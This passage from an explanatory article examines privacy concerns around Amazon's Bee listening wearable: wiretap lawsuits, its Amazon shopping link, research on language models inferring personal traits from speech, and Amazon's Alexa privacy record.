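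| **SoundHound** | Its AI answered a restaurant's phone and transcribed the call | Filed in California state court |
| **Meta** | Its smart glasses recorded a user without the trigger words | Proposed class action, October 2026 |

The Meta case also involves a wearable, but the wearer is the one suing, so Granola is a better comparison for a phone call on the Eclipse. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg considers Granola's position on notice worse than Otter's, because Otter at least sends a visible bot into the meeting. Someone talking to an Eclipse owner sees no bot either. Amazon does remind the owner to ask, whereas the complaint against Granola says its notification features are optional.

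Judges disagree about when a company counts as a third party. In the ConverseNow case, the judge asked whether the company was capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it didn't. Other courts treat such software more like a tape recorder that belongs to the customer.

Bee's encryption could help Amazon under the stricter test, because it is hard to argue that Amazon can use a transcript for itself if it can't read the transcript. The Amazon.com connection weakens that defense, because Amazon then uses something from the conversation to recommend products from its own shop. Holland & Knight also describe a ruling in which undisclosed "phrase-spotting", together with AI analysis of what callers said and felt, was enough to support an eavesdropping claim. Bee presumably has to spot phrases too to find products in a conversation.

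O'Connell puts damages at $5,000 per violation under California's law, and at $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater, under federal law. Owners could be at risk as well as Amazon, since the California and Washington laws apply to individuals.

### When a friend's remark becomes a suggestion

Suppose a Bee owner has turned on the Amazon.com connection, and a friend says over dinner, "I'm going to propose to Sam. I've been looking at rings." The next day, engagement rings might appear on the owner's Amazon homepage.

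It is unclear whether Bee would do this. Amazon refers to "items you mention", which could limit the suggestions to the owner's own words. Bishop describes the feature more broadly, as covering products that "people mention". Even if Bee ignores other speakers when it looks for products, it could mistake the friend for the owner. The owner might also mention the product themselves, for example by replying, "I'll help you find a ring." Bee does keep some of what friends say, as Amazon's example of the friend's book shows.

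The shop may receive very little information about the friend. It would probably infer from the word "ring" alone that the owner wants one. A partner who shares the owner's Amazon account could assume the same, or guess whose secret it is.

**What the friend could learn.** Amazon describes no message to other speakers, so the friend would have to ask the owner or see the owner's screen. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a paper on a similar listening assistant, acknowledges that the people present did not consent and "cannot see or query the profile it keeps". It leaves consent and data retention rules to whoever deploys such a system.

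The friend can ask the owner to turn Bee off, or avoid mentioning the ring. Some AI notetakers let every participant pause the transcription, according to the law firm MoFo, but the owner controls Bee's button. The friend also has no setting that would allow a summary of the dinner without letting it be used for shopping suggestions.

Someone who agrees to Bee taking notes may not have agreed to shopping suggestions drawn from the conversation. The plaintiff suing SoundHound heard a notice that the call would "be recorded", and argues that it didn't disclose that an AI company would use the conversation for its own purposes. A friend who hears only "Bee is taking notes" could make a similar argument about shopping. An owner who wants proper consent can also mention the Amazon.com connection, or turn that connection off before the conversation.

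**What the friend could delete.** The friend can't delete anything directly, because the transcript is in the owner's account. Writing to Amazon may not help either, because the encryption that Korshakov described keeps Amazon from reading about the proposal and should also leave Bee's staff unable to search the transcripts for the friend's words.

The owner can delete the conversation, but that won't remove any copies they have exported to their computer or to another AI agent. If the word "ring" has reached the shop, it is probably linked to the owner's Amazon account, so the friend wouldn't find it by requesting their own data. The friend would have to persuade the owner to delete the conversation and any copies, and then to ask Amazon what the shop received.

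## TechRadar's criticism and the replies to it

In TechRadar's *Amazon's new Bee AI device*, an opinion piece of 20 October 2026, Eric Hal Schwartz objects mainly to Bee's link to Amazon's shop. According to the headline, it is "deeply unsettling" that Bee can turn every conversation into "a shopping opportunity".

The article is more careful than its headline, which describes something Bee might do, not something Amazon has announced. Schwartz acknowledges that the shopping link is off until the user turns it on, that users can delete their transcripts, and that Amazon hasn't said Bee will turn every overheard complaint into a recommendation. Schwartz gives the price as $75 or $100, but that covers only the device. Frontier owners also need Bee Pro to use the shopping link.

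Schwartz's four main claims hold up to different degrees.

| Claim | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| **Conversations reveal wants that a retailer might otherwise never learn of** | Probably true of some remarks, but Amazon hasn't disclosed what reaches its shop |
| **Adding them to purchase history gives a more intimate picture of someone's life** | Research on similar text supports this, but there seem to be no tests of the combination |
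| **Deleting the audio leaves much of the problem, because the text can be as revealing** | True of what people say, less true of what their voices give away |
| **The shopping link shows how Amazon imagines personal AI** | Shopping is part of the plan, but nothing shows that it is the main part |

### Wants that a shop would otherwise miss

Schwartz imagines someone mentioning that their back hurts, their car is making a strange noise or their child has become interested in dinosaurs. Such remarks could prompt useful reminders, but they also reveal "potential purchasing interests that might otherwise never have reached a retailer".

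A retailer would learn more from some of these remarks than from others. The parent will probably search for a dinosaur book soon, so Bee might reveal the interest only a few weeks early. The driver is likely to call a garage. A retailer would gain most from someone with a sore back, who may complain about it for years without thinking of buying anything. Bee's home page advertises suggestions for items users "might need", which seems to cover that case.

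Schwartz also recalls the joke that people only have to mention something aloud for Amazon to recommend it. Coincidence has been a plausible explanation, since people tend to talk about things they also search for. Subscribers who turn on the Amazon.com connection can no longer assume coincidence. They may not know whether a heating pad on their homepage came from a search, a purchase or a chat with a neighbor.

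There seems to be no published research on how well remarks like these predict what people buy. A complaint about a sore back could be worth less to a retailer than a single search for "office chair".

### What software can learn from ordinary talk

Purchase history might show that a customer bought a heating pad, while a transcript might show how they hurt their back, that they fear losing their job over it, and that their husband is tired of hearing about it. Schwartz understandably expects "a much more intimate picture" from combining the two.

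Language models can also infer facts nobody states. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, warns that they can work out someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. Psychologists have tested whether models can detect less obvious traits, such as mental health.

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to talk for about a minute each day about the day's most significant event. Most did this for around two weeks. Six language models then rated each person, from the transcripts alone, for five kinds of psychological problem, including negative emotion, withdrawal from others and poor self-control.

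On average, the models' ratings correlated with people's own reports at 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation for negative emotion was 0.61. In earlier research, ratings by friends, relatives and others who knew the person correlated with self-reports at about 0.43 to 0.45.

The models did this with only about 1,800 words in total from a typical participant. Korshakov estimates that Bee captures more than ten times as much in a day, although that includes what other people say.

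A correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between people, which leaves plenty of room for error. The researchers also asked participants how they behaved and felt, while much of the conversation Bee picks up is about everyday matters such as dish soap and train times. Ringwald and colleagues caution that natural conversation may give different results.

Evidence from personality research is mixed. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate people's personalities from video diaries and recordings of whatever was on their minds. The ratings matched people's own about as well as those of friends and family usually do, or better. In its summary, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan suggests that AI may understand people better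 than those closest to them. It also says that the study did not test AI against friends or family, so the comparison depends on earlier research.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reported much weaker results. It used 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and none of the three models tested had a correlation above 0.27 with people's own answers. Likely reasons include the use of smaller or older models and a personality test with only ten questions. The disagreement makes it hard to say how well Bee's software would do, especially since Bee's transcripts are messier than an interview.

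The models in that study were much more consistent than accurate. When the researchers repeated the task, one model gave nearly the same personality ratings each time, even though the ratings were poor. A Bee user who sees the same insight every week could easily take the repetition as confirmation.

*Before You Say It*, the study in which 14 people wore an always-on smartwatch, tested whether a model could predict how someone would respond in conversation. One example was whether they would share an idea with a supervisor or just agree. Another model scored the predictions from 0 to 1, and 40 human raters checked a sample of the results.

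| What the model knew | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Only the conversation so far** | 0.463 |
| **The person's earlier transcripts as well** | 0.502 |
| **Patterns drawn from those transcripts** | 0.597 |
| **Patterns drawn from another participant's transcripts** | 0.460 |

Using another person's patterns did not help, so the improvement came from patterns specific to the speaker. Predictions also improved as the system gathered more conversation. It had only seven to ten days' worth, whereas Bee can collect months. But the study was small, and the patterns made predictions worse for one participant.

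The paper opens with an imagined example about impulse buying, in which a system learns from someone's conversations that they tend to buy things they later regret, and might remind them before they do it again. A shop could use the same prediction to time an offer. There is no sign that Amazon does this, and the study did not test whether the system could predict purchases.

These studies support Schwartz's claim as it applies to the transcripts. Bee's software can probably build a fairly intimate profile of its user, with some mistakes, and users who want insights are paying for that. Whether Amazon's shop receives any of the profile depends on what the Amazon.com connection sends.

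Even product names could together reveal personal details. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a paper on how people react to what models infer about them, notes that a model can infer more of these details over repeated interactions. "Ginger tea" alone means little, but ginger tea, compression socks and a body pillow in the same month suggest a pregnancy.

### What deleting the audio achieves

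Schwartz argues that the information Bee extracts from conversations can reveal as much as a recording would. This is true of a friend's medical diagnosis, which is just as private in writing as in speech, although a recording also contains the friend's voice.

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what a speaker's voice reveals beyond the words. They gave 13 AI models more than 22,000 audio clips, mainly from public lectures, and asked about eight traits of the speakers, including age, income and health. With only transcripts, the models were much less accurate than with the audio, and even less accurate than random guessing.

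Many of the models' guesses from voices were not very reliable, though. The open-source models identified gender correctly 93% of the time on average, but income only 26% of the time and education 15%. Using lectures also favors audio in the comparison with text, because a lecturer explaining chemistry says much less about their own life than people talking over dinner do.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, combined the two sources by using one model to process the audio and another to reason about its output. This method beat text-only methods at inferring personal traits by 15.5% to 23.5%. Some of the test clips came from television dramas, where actors may make a character's traits unusually easy to hear.

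Deleting the audio therefore helps more than Schwartz's comparison implies, because it removes clues that the words don't contain. But Schwartz is right that it doesn't solve the problem. *Before You Say It* gives a reason to worry about the information Bee extracts, because a short list of someone's habits helped the model more than their full transcripts did.

### Whether the shopping link reveals Amazon's aims

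According to Schwartz, the link shows how Amazon imagines the future of personal AI, with devices that observe more of people's lives to anticipate their needs. Bee's promise to use "insights from your life" for shopping suggestions fits that description.

The case that shopping is the product's purpose is weaker, because Amazon.com is only one of Bee Pro's connections and Bee had planned shopping suggestions before Amazon bought the company. The subscription may also earn Amazon more from most customers than the suggestions do.

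Other companies are developing similar products, though they don't have a shop like Amazon's. Siegler, whose review appeared on 25 October, mentions a coming Meta device called the Muse Charm, one that OpenAI is making with the designer Jony Ive, and a planned Apple Watch feature that sounds much like Bee. Siegler sees the same idea behind all of these products, which is that you needn't type a request if a device can listen and work out what you need before you ask.

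Schwartz calls personalized shopping a "depressing, if inevitable destination for AI tools", while Siegler finds what Bee can do "sort of mind-blowing". They largely agree about where the technology is going, and more evidence probably wouldn't settle which reaction is right. Someone who often forgets to buy dish soap may welcome a suggestion that Schwartz would find intrusive.

### Amazon's record with Alexa

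Schwartz doubts that Amazon's promises about user control are enough. The company's history with Alexa somewhat supports that doubt, though some parts of that history are more relevant to Bee than others.

Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice and location data for years and deceived parents about it (AP, 2023). The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, also alleged that Amazon had prevented parents from using their legal right to delete the data. Amazon disputed the claims and denied breaking the law. Because it settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

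Besides the payment, the proposed court order barred Amazon from using voice or location data to create or improve products if customers had asked Amazon to delete it, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Security Magazine adds that Amazon could not misrepresent its privacy policies for such data. These terms could also help Bee users, but it is unclear whether the text Bee makes from speech counts as voice information.

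Amazon also agreed to pay $5.8 million in refunds over alleged privacy violations involving Ring, its doorbell camera business. According to BGR, that case concerned employees and contractors who had access to customers' footage. BGR also mentions reports that human reviewers had listened to Alexa recordings, and says Amazon let customers opt out only after a backlash.

Bee Private Compute directly addresses staff access, so a Bee user doesn't have to rely on Amazon's word as much as a Ring customer did. The encryption doesn't help with deletion once information has reached Amazon's shop, and the allegations about children's recordings are a better reason for caution on that point than the Ring case.

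A later change to Alexa is more relevant to the opt-in. Owners of three Echo models could process their commands on the device instead of sending recordings to Amazon. In March 2025, Amazon emailed them that this option would end two weeks later, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon moved them to the setting that deletes recordings after Alexa processes the request. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, attributed the change to Amazon's plans for generative AI.

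Customers who had chosen not to send Amazon their voice recordings therefore had to start sending them or stop using voice commands. The change affected only some Echo owners, and Amazon warned them, but it shows that a company can remove a privacy setting after people have bought a device because of it. The Conversation (2025) pointed out that customers who chose not to save recordings would also lose personalized features.

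BGR gives another example from early 2026, when Amazon moved all Prime members to Alexa+ without letting them opt out. Amazon hasn't suggested that it will turn on Bee's shopping link for anyone, but subscribers who prefer it off may want to check the setting after major updates.

Outside researchers could also check whether the setting works. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) examined similar questions for Echo speakers. Researchers could set up two new Bee accounts with the Amazon.com connection off, talk about back pain near only one of the devices, and see whether heating pads appeared on that account's homepage. They could then repeat the test with the connection on to see how directly Bee's suggestions follow from what people say.

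### What people who like Bee say

Siegler's review is favorable, but it never mentions the shopping link, so it doesn't answer Schwartz's main objection. Siegler bought the device almost on a whim and was "honestly shocked" by how well it worked. He also calls it a bit creepy, and can't decide whether every large technology company will copy it or whether a backlash will get it "banned everywhere". He suspects public resistance to listening devices could matter more than anything Amazon says about privacy.

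Schwartz also sees some value in Bee. He would like an assistant to remind him that he promised to call someone, and thinks people with memory difficulties could benefit from searchable conversations. He objects to a casual remark about needing new shoes becoming a sales opportunity. If something is that important, he concludes, "maybe just write it down."

The advice to write things down doesn't work for everyone. A user with hearing loss, who can't write down what they didn't hear, calls the device "one of the most helpful tools in my daily life" in a review on Bee's home page. Another user, who has ADHD, says Bee revealed patterns in their interactions with others, which a shopping list wouldn't do, and that these patterns are helping them improve their life.

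Bee's mistakes could also harm these users more. If a doctor says "twice a day" and Bee's summary says "once a day", someone who heard the doctor may notice the error, but a person who missed the remark has only the summary and no audio to check it against.

The 4.8 App Store rating on the same page suggests that more users are satisfied than the few whose reviews Bee chose to display, although people who stopped using Bee early may never have rated it.

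The help these users describe doesn't depend on the Amazon.com connection, so a customer who shares Schwartz's dislike of shopping suggestions can leave the connection off and still use Bee as a memory aid.
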